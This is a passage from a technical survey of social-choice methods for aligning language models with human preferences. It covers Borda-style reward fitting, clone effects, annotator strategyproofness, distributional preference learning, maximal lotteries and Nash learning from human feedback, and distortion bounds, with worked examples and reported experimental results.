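B now leads, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. Its easy wins over B′ count as much as wins over a serious competitor.

Exact duplicates can also change the result. Suppose B beats A 60% of the time, A beats C 65% of the time, and B and C are even. B's average win rate is 55% and A's is 52.5%. If the pool contains two copies of C, A's average rises to 56.7% and B's falls to 53.3%, because A does better against C than B does.

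Political scientists have known about this weakness for decades. In *Borda count in n dimensional issue space*, Feld and Grofman show that when candidates differ on several issues, whoever chooses which alternatives to include can manipulate the outcome. In language-model training, the alternatives are usually responses that a model generated. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model tends to produce many paraphrases of a few answers. The number of paraphrases depends on how the developer samples and filters the responses, but it can affect the rewards as if it were evidence of what people want.

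Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how different it is from the others. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the pool. They multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses, and the fitted rewards follow a weighted Borda score.

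For example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1) gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the other two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Without weights, the pair would make up 1/2 of the pool, compared with 1/3 for the third response before the duplicate was added.

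Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a new response has little effect on the weighted rewards if it is similar enough to an existing one. They tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o mini both to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted rewards hardly changed. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

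The guarantee also assumes that people are nearly indifferent between near-duplicates, so it doesn't cover B and B′, because everyone consistently prefers B. If A has half the weight and B and B′ have a quarter each, B still leads A by 0.575 to 0.55. If people were evenly split between B and B′, A would lead B by 0.55 to 0.45.

A developer must also decide which responses count as similar. Halpern and colleagues note that the weights depend on how the space represents texts, how it measures distance and where its boundaries lie. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may be close together in such a space even though their utilities differ greatly. The theory also assumes that each response appears in many comparisons, but a generated response often appears in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, which again requires a measure of similarity.

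### When Borda serves average utility well

The Borda score favours broadly acceptable options, such as the wine in Saari's example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes it as favouring consensus candidates over divisive ones. Critics reply that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues see a benefit in compressing extreme utilities, since it can be dangerous to let a small group's extreme preferences give it more influence.

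There is also a case for Borda based on average utility itself. In *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, Weber (1978) studied elections in which each voter's utility for each candidate is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. He measured a rule's effectiveness on a scale where choosing a candidate at random scores 0% and always choosing the one with the highest average utility scores 100%. With many voters and m candidates, Borda's effectiveness is √(m/(m + 1)).

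| Candidates | One vote per voter | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 86.6% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 95.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

Borda works well here because rank is a good guide to utility. With three candidates and utilities between 0 and 1, a voter's first, second and third choices are worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on average, which are equally spaced, like Borda's points. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) reports later proofs that under these assumptions Borda gives the highest expected average utility of any rule based on rankings, whatever the number of voters.

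Even the best rule based on rankings loses some expected utility. In Weber's three-candidate election, a ballot that lets each voter either support one candidate or oppose one is 87.5% effective, slightly more than Borda. It lets voters show whether their middle candidate is closer to their favourite or to their least favourite.

Other distributions of utility require different points. Armstrong and Mattei explain that the best number of points for each rank is the average utility of the option a voter puts there. If utilities follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a voter's first, second and third choices are worth 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33 on average, so moving from second to first should count twice as much as moving from third to second.

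Pairwise comparisons don't provide enough information to use those points. Suppose two voters rank three options B, A, C and C, A, B, and two other voters rank them A, B, C and C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie within each pair of voters, but both voters in the first pair rank A second, while one voter in the second pair ranks it first and the other ranks it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only rank-based points rule that a developer can calculate from pairwise percentages alone.

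Simulations suggest that Borda often does well beyond the uniform case. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, found that Borda performed well in several models of an electorate, while plurality voting, in which each voter votes for one candidate, performed poorly. Armstrong and Mattei placed voters and options at random in a cube and made utility fall with distance. Borda did almost as well as a scoring rule that a computer had optimized for that setting.

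These results depend on how the models distribute utility. In Weber's model, nobody has systematically more at stake than anyone else, which rules out cases like the Pell Grant. His candidates also become almost equally good as the electorate grows. With 10,000 voters, their average utilities have a standard deviation of about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a voting method can score high on effectiveness while adding very little utility. The results are much less reassuring if the aim is to avoid the worst outcomes, because Borda's worst-case guarantees are weak.

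### Misreporting and majority labels

Under Borda, people can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose three people rank A first, B second and C third, while two others rank B first, C second and A third. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the first three say they prefer C to B, B falls to 4 points, C rises to 5, and A wins with 6. An annotator can do the same by marking down the strongest rival to a favourite response. This is harder for someone who sees only a random sample of pairs and doesn't know how the others will choose.

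*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods that learn a separate reward function for each annotator and then combine them give annotators a reason to lie. With one of these methods, a single dishonest annotator can in the worst case reduce average utility almost to zero, even though the best policy would do well. In the paper's example, this annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

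A method is strategyproof if annotators can never gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

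Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the possible rewards and policies. Their method takes the median of the annotators' estimated reward parameters, so exaggerating a preference has little effect, and then cautiously estimates each policy's value. Under their assumptions, the incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator provides more comparisons, and the average utility approaches the maximum as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

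Voting rules differ in how easy they are to manipulate. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) tested 54 of them on elections generated from surveys and theoretical models. Most were similarly good at choosing the candidate with the highest total utility. The Hare system, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, was one of the two most resistant to strategic voting. But it needs full rankings, and most preference datasets contain only pairwise comparisons.

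Developers can change the voting rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. With enough judgments, a 51% preference and a 99% preference both become 100%. A response's average win rate is then the share of other responses it beats by a majority, and ranking responses by that share is the Copeland rule. A response that beats every other response by a majority always comes first under this rule.

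Using Copeland can raise or lower average utility. In the example where 60% of people value A at 10, Copeland correctly puts A first and keeps it ahead of B after B′ is added. In the Pell Grant example, however, it treats an 80% majority as unanimous and makes the reward for mentioning the grant as low as the fit allows.

With only a few judgments per pair, the result lies between Borda and Copeland. If three random people judge each pair, for instance, an option that 60% of people prefer has a 65% chance of winning the majority vote.

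### Learning a distribution for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which replaces a response's single score with a distribution of utilities. The spread is meant to represent disagreement that would remain even with unlimited data. One version gives each response a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and calculates the chance that one response beats another using the earlier formula for two independent normal outcomes. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utilities. Both learn from ordinary comparisons, without information about who made each one.

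The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Reward models could initially predict from the prompt which standard applied, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters as reward models.

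The method detects disagreement by measuring how much of the total variation in utility comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response. A lower share suggests more disagreement. For the version that uses means and standard deviations, the share was 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. The other version showed the same pattern, with 63%, 53% and 41%. The method therefore detected the conflict between the two standards without labels for them.

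They also used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. A risk-averse version of the method scored each response by the lowest 1% of its distribution instead of its average.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
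| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, average score | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten utilities, average score | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten utilities, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from risk aversion, since scoring responses by their average made both versions worse than the standard model on jailbreaks. Harmful responses tended to have a wide spread of scores because they did well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. The experiment tested which responses the reward models preferred, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with them.

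Risk aversion would not fix the Pell Grant example. If leaving out the grant is worth 0 to everyone, mentioning it has a worst case of −1, so a risk-averse model would still leave it out despite the average gain of 1.2. The learned distributions also depend on assumptions that can't be fully tested with comparisons. The method treats the utilities of two responses as independent, although the same person judges both, and it still can't distinguish a gain of 10 for low-income students from a gain of 1,000.

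## Condorcet winners, maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The Borda score lets an option make up for losing to one rival by winning easily against another. Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, thought instead that an option should win if a majority prefers it to each alternative taken one at a time. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner. Some groups have none because their majority preferences go in a circle. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) aims for the Condorcet winner where there is one. Otherwise it aims for a mixture of responses that no other policy beats more than half the time.

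### Three criteria, three winners

Suppose seven colleagues are choosing a place for lunch, and one of them is vegan. The table gives each person's utility for each place.

| | Burger bar | Pizzeria | Vegan café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two people | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| The vegan | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Average utility | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Borda score (average win rate) | 57% | 64% | 29% |

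The burger bar is the Condorcet winner, because the same four people prefer it to the pizzeria and to the café. The pizzeria has the highest Borda score. It loses to the burger bar by four votes to three but beats the café by six to one. The café has the highest average utility, although it loses to both other places in a majority vote.

Neither the Borda nor the Condorcet criterion always picks the option with the higher average utility. Here the Borda winner's average is slightly higher, but the Condorcet winner did better in the earlier example where 60% of people valued option A at 10. In that example, A was the Condorcet winner and had an average utility of 6, compared with 2.8 for the Borda winner.

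### Majority cycles

A group can have circular preferences even if each member has a consistent ranking. Munos and colleagues show this by using the numbers on the three dice that beat each other in a circle as the scores that three people give to three responses.

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Person 1 ranks the responses C, A, B. Person 2 ranks them B, C, A, and person 3 ranks them A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which makes a Condorcet cycle. Each majority is 2/3, compared with 5/9 for the dice, because each person compares only their own scores.

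If the scores are utilities, all three responses average 5, so average utility produces a tie rather than a cycle. But whichever single response a majority rule picks, there is another that two-thirds of the group prefer. Choosing at random with the right probabilities avoids this.

### Solving a cycle

The margin of one option over another is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. Suppose a beats b by a margin of 0.2 (60% to 40%), b beats c by 0.4 (70% to 30%), and c beats a by 0.6 (80% to 20%). A maximal lottery chooses the three options with probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(c) such that its average margin against every rival is at least zero. The three conditions are:

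- against a: −0.2 p(b) + 0.6 p(c) ≥ 0
- against b: 0.2 p(a) − 0.4 p(c) ≥ 0
- against c: −0.6 p(a) + 0.4 p(b) ≥ 0

In this cycle, all three conditions hold with equality. The condition against a gives p(b) = 3p(c), and the condition against b gives p(a) = 2p(c). Since the probabilities add up to 1, p(a) = 1/3, p(b) = 1/2 and p(c) = 1/6. This lottery ties with each option, so it also ties with every mixture of them.

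In any cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Option b gets half the probability because c beats a so heavily and b is the option that beats c. If the lottery chose a more often, a rival could exploit this by always choosing c. Options b and c have equal Borda scores, yet b gets three times c's probability. If the lottery chose each option a third of the time, a rival who always chose b would win 53% of the time.

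These margins are larger than a group of people could produce if each person ranked the options consistently. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so the margins around the cycle can add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.2. Noisy judges could produce margins this large. Halving every margin reduces the total to 0.6 and leaves the lottery unchanged, because the lottery depends only on the ratios between the margins.

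### Properties and names

Every set of options has a maximal lottery, because the conditions describe a symmetric game in which each side can guarantee a tie. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that linear programming finds an exact solution efficiently.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair is tied, a single response is an equilibrium only in this case. They describe the mixing in all other cases as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is a cycle at the top. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the lottery chooses that response every time, and the other 49% get nothing they prefer. Even in a cycle, the lottery may leave out some responses.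 In Liu and colleagues' example of a four-response cycle, it divides its probability equally among three and never chooses the fourth.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that choosing a maximal lottery is the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Population-consistency means that if the rule chooses a lottery for each of two separate groups, it also chooses that lottery for the groups combined. Composition-consistency means that replacing an option with several close variants affects only how that option's probability is divided among the variants. In the earlier example, adding B′ just below B moved the Borda win from A to B. The maximal lottery chooses A with or without B′, because 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to B′.

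The theorem offers one way to settle the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Several theorists had treated population-consistency as the defining property of Borda's rule, but maximal lotteries have this property and also choose Condorcet winners. Randomness is essential, since *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) shows that no deterministic rule can combine population-consistency with even a weaker protection against clones.

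Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their first choice, satisfies that weaker pair of conditions, but it can reject a Condorcet winner. Under this rule, the seven colleagues would go to the café one time in seven. Their average utility would then be about 2.4, higher than at either the burger bar or the pizzeria.

Halpern and colleagues point out a limit to the protection against clones. A near-duplicate can change the lottery, however similar it is to the original. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, so the lottery always chooses A. If someone then adds a slightly better version of B that everyone prefers to B and 50.1% prefer to A, the lottery always chooses the new option.

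Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed them in the 1980s. Fishburn's theory of circular preferences uses the same mathematics. Machine-learning researchers later found the same solution and named it the von Neumann winner. Some call it the minimax winner, but the minimax voting rule is a different method, which picks the single option whose worst defeat is smallest (b in the cycle above).

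### Nash learning, step by step

Munos and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Instead of a reward model, they train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. They suggest starting with a language model that can pick the better response, then adjusting it to match human choices.

A preference model takes both responses as input together, so it can represent cycles. It also depends less on which responses are in the training data, because the share of people who prefer y to y′ stays the same regardless of the other responses. With limited data, the selection of responses still matters, since the model will be less accurate for kinds of response that are rare in that data.

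The next step defines a game between two policies, π and π′. The payoff to π is the probability that a person prefers a random response from π to a random response from π′:

P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ drawn from π′.

The goal is the policy with the best worst-case payoff. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, this policy is the maximal lottery.

Developers usually want to stay close to the reference policy μ, so Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player:

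P(π ≻ π′) − λ KL(π, μ) + λ KL(π′, μ).

The second penalty has a plus sign because the opponent's divergence counts in π's favour. This penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. In the cycle of a, b and c, with λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that chooses each option with probability 1/3, the equilibrium probabilities are about 24%, 48% and 28%. As λ approaches zero, these probabilities approach 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

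Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximizing a reward. If a developer repeatedly trained a model to beat its previous version, training would never settle in this cycle, because the best reply to a is c, the best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a. Some standard methods converge, but only in the average of all past policies. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) explains that deploying this average would require enormous storage and computation, so researchers want the final policy itself to be close to the equilibrium.

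Munos and colleagues achieve this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent. Each round has two steps, with a step size η:

1. Form an opponent π̃ by moving the current policy slightly towards the reference: π̃(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηλ) μ(y)^(ηλ).
2. Raise the probability of responses that do well against this opponent: new π(y) ∝ π̃(y) e^(η P(y ≻ π̃)).

Here ∝ means "proportional to". As an example, the same cycle can be run with η = 1 and λ = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities. Against that starting policy, a wins 43% of the time, while b and c each win 53%. The first round therefore lowers the probability of a to 31.1% and raises b and c to 34.4% each. Because a is now less common, c wins less often, and the second round puts b slightly ahead of c, at 35.6% to 35.2%.

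If the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule, the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). With λ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds, though fewer may be enough.

The proof assumes that the algorithm can list every response and its probability. For a real language model, Munos and colleagues instead generate one response from the current model and another from a token-by-token approximation of the mixed opponent. The preference model's output for the pair is the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

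They also use Elo ratings, the scores used in chess, to argue that NLHF does not always choose the policy with the highest reward. On the chess scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the mixture in their earlier three-response example has an average rating of 127. The steady option is rated 120, but it wins slightly more than half its comparisons with the mixture, so NLHF chooses the lower-rated policy. For someone who thinks the ratings measure response quality, this is an argument against NLHF.

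### The first experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The opponent was a mixture of the current model and the original one, and they varied the mixing weight between 0 (only the current model) and 1 (only the original).

| Trained model | Win rate against original model | Win rate against RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
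| Self-play (weight 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Fixed opponent (weight 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Training against a fixed opponent produced the worst results on both measures, even though its only aim was to beat that opponent. The win rates against the original model are also so high that they hide large differences between the trained models.

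A review, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), cites the 59.8% as the result for NLHF against RLHF. That figure came from the best of six mixing weights, and the other five gave results from 28% to 56%. Munos and colleagues say they were not trying to show that either method is better. They did not tune the settings carefully, and the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

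### Later algorithms

Most later methods train the model against its current policy and differ in the information they require about each response. The ideal update raises a response's probability according to its win rate against that policy. Estimating this win rate accurately requires many comparisons per response.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid the estimate in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO). Their method samples two responses from the current policy, records only which one wins, and adjusts the log odds between them towards a fixed target in the winner's favour. Because each response's opponent is a random draw from the current policy, the wins and losses average out over many pairs to the win rate required for the ideal update. The loss function also includes terms that keep the new policy close to both the current and reference policies.

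Liu and colleagues take another approach with Nash rejection sampling (Nash-RS). With a KL penalty, the opponent's best reply to any policy has an explicit formula, so they can replace the two-player game with a single maximization problem. To sample from that best reply, they generate responses from the reference model and are more likely to keep those that do well against the current policy.

| Method | Opponent in each round | What it computes |
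|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | Preference probability for each pair |
| Direct Nash optimization (DNO) | Current policy | Win rate of each response; the practical version uses direct preference optimization on new pairs instead |
| Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) | Current policy | Rough win rate of each response, estimated from the sampled data |
| INPO | Current policy | Only the winner of each pair |
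| Nash-RS | Best reply to current policy | Preference probability against samples from that reply |

Zhang and colleagues compared several of these methods by training the same 8-billion-parameter model, based on Llama 3, for three rounds. The scores below are win rates against fixed sets of answers on two automated tests, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Method | Source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
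|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative direct preference optimization | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative direct preference optimization | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO did best, but preference cycles can't explain most of its lead. It beat iterative direct preference optimization by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval when both used the reward model, which gives every response one score and so never produces cyclic preferences. Switching INPO to the preference model added another 5 points, some of which may come from more accurate judgments. The tests count wins, so they can't show whether INPO increased average utility.

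Liu and colleagues report that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained with Nash-RS on 2,048 prompts, had a win rate of 60.55% against the same model before training. That is a weak baseline.

Much recent work concerns the reliability and speed of training. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that standard iterative training may explore too little, with losses that can grow exponentially in 1/λ. Their method, ENPO, removes this exponential growth by looking for responses that could challenge the current policy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* drops the KL penalty and proves that optimistic multiplicative weights update converges to equilibrium exponentially fast if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability.

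*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the two-player game to more players. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one policy commits to a response before the other replies.

### When one reward can represent the majority

The case for replacing reward models depends partly on how common Condorcet cycles are. Liu and colleagues prove that a reward can agree with every majority if and only if there are no such cycles. Agreement here means that whenever one response has a higher reward than another, a majority prefers the response with the higher reward.

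Rewards are numbers, so they can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If there is no cycle and no tie, some response beats all the others. We can give that response the highest reward, then repeat with the rest until every response has a reward. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking the responses three at a time is enough to rule out cycles.

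RLHF may not find a suitable reward even when the theorem shows that one exists. The seven colleagues' majority preferences contain no cycle, so a suitable reward exists, and it ranks the burger bar first. But a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by Borda score, which puts the pizzeria first.

To estimate how often cycles occur, Liu and colleagues first assume that each labeler is equally likely to have any ranking. With three labelers and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) form a cycle. They also simulated populations with varying shares of people holding each of the six rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. With at least three labelers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three labelers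 and n responses.

These results are weaker evidence against reward models than they may seem. If every ranking is equally likely, the wider population is split evenly on every pair, and a reward model that gave all responses the same score would match its preferences exactly. The cycles come from having only a few labelers. An extended version of *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) allows some responses to be more popular than others and finds the same exponential approach to 1, but with constants that may depend on the number of labelers. Under that model, if there are enough labelers, the more popular response in each pair wins, so the cycles disappear for any fixed set of responses.

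Real populations sometimes have cyclic preferences. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard documented a cycle among Danish voters in 2001. Political scientists who pooled studies of 265 elections found cycles in 25 of them (9.4%), which may be an overestimate because scholars are more likely to write about an election that has one. Elections usually have few candidates, whereas a language model can produce thousands of responses to a prompt. But many of those responses are paraphrases, and people may rank the rest on a common standard such as accuracy, which makes cycles less likely.

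### Majority size and intensity

A common objection to NLHF is that its result depends on how many people prefer a response but not on how much they care. Without a KL penalty, the size of the majority matters only when majority preferences form a cycle, since a Condorcet winner is chosen whether it has 51% support or 99%. In the lunch example, raising the vegan's utility for the café from 20 to 2,000 would not change the choice of the burger bar.

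The same is true in the Pell Grant example, where mentioning the grant loses 80% of comparisons but raises average utility. A model trained with unpenalized NLHF never mentions it. If the original model mentioned it half the time, penalized NLHF reduces this to 43% with λ = 1 and to 5% with λ = 0.1. RLHF reduced it to 20% with λ = 1. NLHF has a smaller effect at the same λ because win probabilities have a narrower range, not because it gives the minority more weight.

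Defenders can reply that if people always choose the option with the higher utility, no method could recover how strongly they prefer it. Noisy choices do carry some information about the strength of a preference, and the equilibrium depends on it. If the seven colleagues follow the Bradley-Terry model, for example, the Condorcet winner depends on the steepness β.

| Choices | Condorcet winner | Win rates against the other two |
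|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | Burger bar | 57% and 57% |
| β = 1 | Pizzeria | 51% and 63% |
| β = 0.1 | Vegan café | 53% and 53% |

With β = 0.1, the six others choose almost at random between places they value similarly, while the vegan still chooses the café about 86% of the time, so the place with the highest average utility wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under the Bradley-Terry model with steep choices, NLHF has essentially the best worst-case guarantee of average utility that any method can get from anonymous comparisons. But the guarantee weakens as β increases, and people with much at stake may still be too few to change the result.

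### Preferences over mixtures

NLHF also assumes that preferences over mixtures are linear. If a policy gives responses A and B half the time each, its win rate against any rival must be the average of A's and B's win rates. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) question this assumption in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*.

They imagine two driving policies for an autonomous car. One is comfortable but slow, the other is fast but uncomfortable, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. By linearity, an equal mixture of the two should win 45% of comparisons with the comfortable policy. But a majority might prefer the mixture to either policy, because it is acceptably comfortable and acceptably fast.

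They looked for this effect in a simulated driving environment. About 50 people compared five policies, and policy C beat each of the others, which made it the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery. The researchers then built a mixture that used policy E 65% of the time and C 31% of the time, with small shares of the rest. In a second group of 41 people, 66% preferred the mixture to C, compared with the roughly 42% expected under linearity.

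The evidence that people preferred the mixture to both of its main components is weaker. Only 51% (21 of 41 people) preferred it to E, close to the 53% that linearity predicts. The researchers also tested another mixture, and 71% of people preferred C to it. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the successful mixture's win over C, but a simple correction for testing two mixtures would raise it to about 0.06.

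Bhatia and colleagues propose asking people to compare policies on separate criteria, such as speed and collision risk, and assuming linearity only within each criterion. A developer specifies which combinations of win rates are acceptable, then looks for the mixture of policies, called a Blackwell winner, that comes closest to achieving one against every rival. This method uses more information than a single overall comparison, but it requires the developer to judge which combinations are acceptable.

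The car in the experiment chose a new policy every 18 time steps, so each passenger experienced a blend of several driving styles within one trip. One reply is that this blend is a new option rather than a lottery over the old ones. A developer could add the blend to the list of options, collect comparisons and solve the game again.

In most language-model training, a person sees one complete response from each of two policies and picks the better one. The win rate of a mixture is then, by definition, the weighted average of the win rates of the policies in it, whatever people's preferences are. This linearity could fail if people judged a model over a long conversation, where switching between two styles might be better or worse than using either alone. It could also fail if they cared about the policy as a whole, for instance because they wanted everyone who asks the same question to get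 the same answer.

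## How much average utility can be lost when only wins are observed

RLHF and Nash learning both start from records of which response people preferred. How often people choose a response depends partly on how much better they think it is, but these frequencies don't fully determine average utility, so any method that relies on them can lose some utility. When each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, an exact formula gives the largest unavoidable loss.

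### Why win rates do not determine average utility

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and a person prefers response x to response y with probability ½ + ½(u(x) − u(y)). Averaging over people gives a win rate of ½ + ½(U(x) − U(y)), where U is average utility. A 60% win rate would then always mean that x's average utility is 0.2 higher, however much people disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, cite a voting model with a similar property. Each person votes for one option with probability equal to its utility to them, so an option's vote count is an unbiased estimate of its total utility.

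This works only because the choice probability is linear in utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any other choice curve, two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities.

The Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the difference in utility grows. With β = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Suppose 20% of people value x at 1 and y at 0, while the other 80% value x at 0 and y at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses x and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so x's overall win rate is 50%, but the average utility is 0.20 for x and 0.08 for y. Swapping x and y gives a population in which y is better and the win rate is still 50%. If each person answers only once, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations.

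The minority's utility difference of 1 moves its choices 49 percentage points away from an even split, while the majority's difference of 0.1 moves its choices 12 points. A unit of utility therefore counts about two and a half times as much in the small preference as in the large one. Fitting a more careful reward model of the same kind doesn't help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a family of models can explain every individual's choices and still fail to explain the population's.

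### Distortion

Distortion measures the loss as the ratio of the best average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility that was possible.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion as a measure for voting rules in 2006. Early results were bleak because they assumed noiseless rankings, which are the same whether a voter loves the first choice or barely prefers it. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), without further assumptions no deterministic rule has bounded distortion, and with many voters the best randomized rule picks a winner completely at random. Even if every voter's utilities are on a common scale, the distortion of any rule can grow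 at least as fast as the square root of the number of candidates.

Some researchers have obtained better bounds by restricting utilities. One approach treats utilities as distances, so voters who like the same candidate must have similar opinions of the others. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* instead assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features. Its bounds depend on the number of features, so adding duplicate candidates does not weaken them.

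Gölz and colleagues assume a specific model of how people choose but allow any pattern of disagreement among them. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone. In the basic version, each person compares one random pair and the number of people is unlimited. The goal is average utility, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also takes as the target for a reward model when users differ.

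### A bound from two straight lines

The main bound comes from plotting a person's chance of preferring x to y, minus one half, against the difference in utility d = u(x) − u(y). The curve's tangent at the origin has slope T = β/4. At d = 1 the curve's height is S = σ(β) − ½, where σ is the logistic function, so S is also the slope of the line through the origin and that point. The curve lies between the tangent and this line, with the tangent above it when d is positive and below it when d is negative.

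For someone who thinks x is better, the curve is therefore at most T(u(x) − u(y)). For someone who thinks y is better, it is at most S(u(x) − u(y)). Since S is no larger than T and utilities are never negative, both limits are at most T u(x) − S u(y). This expression is linear, so averaging over people gives

win rate of x over y − ½ ≤ T U(x) − S U(y).

If x wins at least half the time, the left side is at least zero, and so U(y) is at most T/S times U(x). This ratio is

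D = T/S = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

An option that does not lose to another therefore has at least 1/D of the other's average utility.

| β | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | D | Guaranteed share of the other option's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

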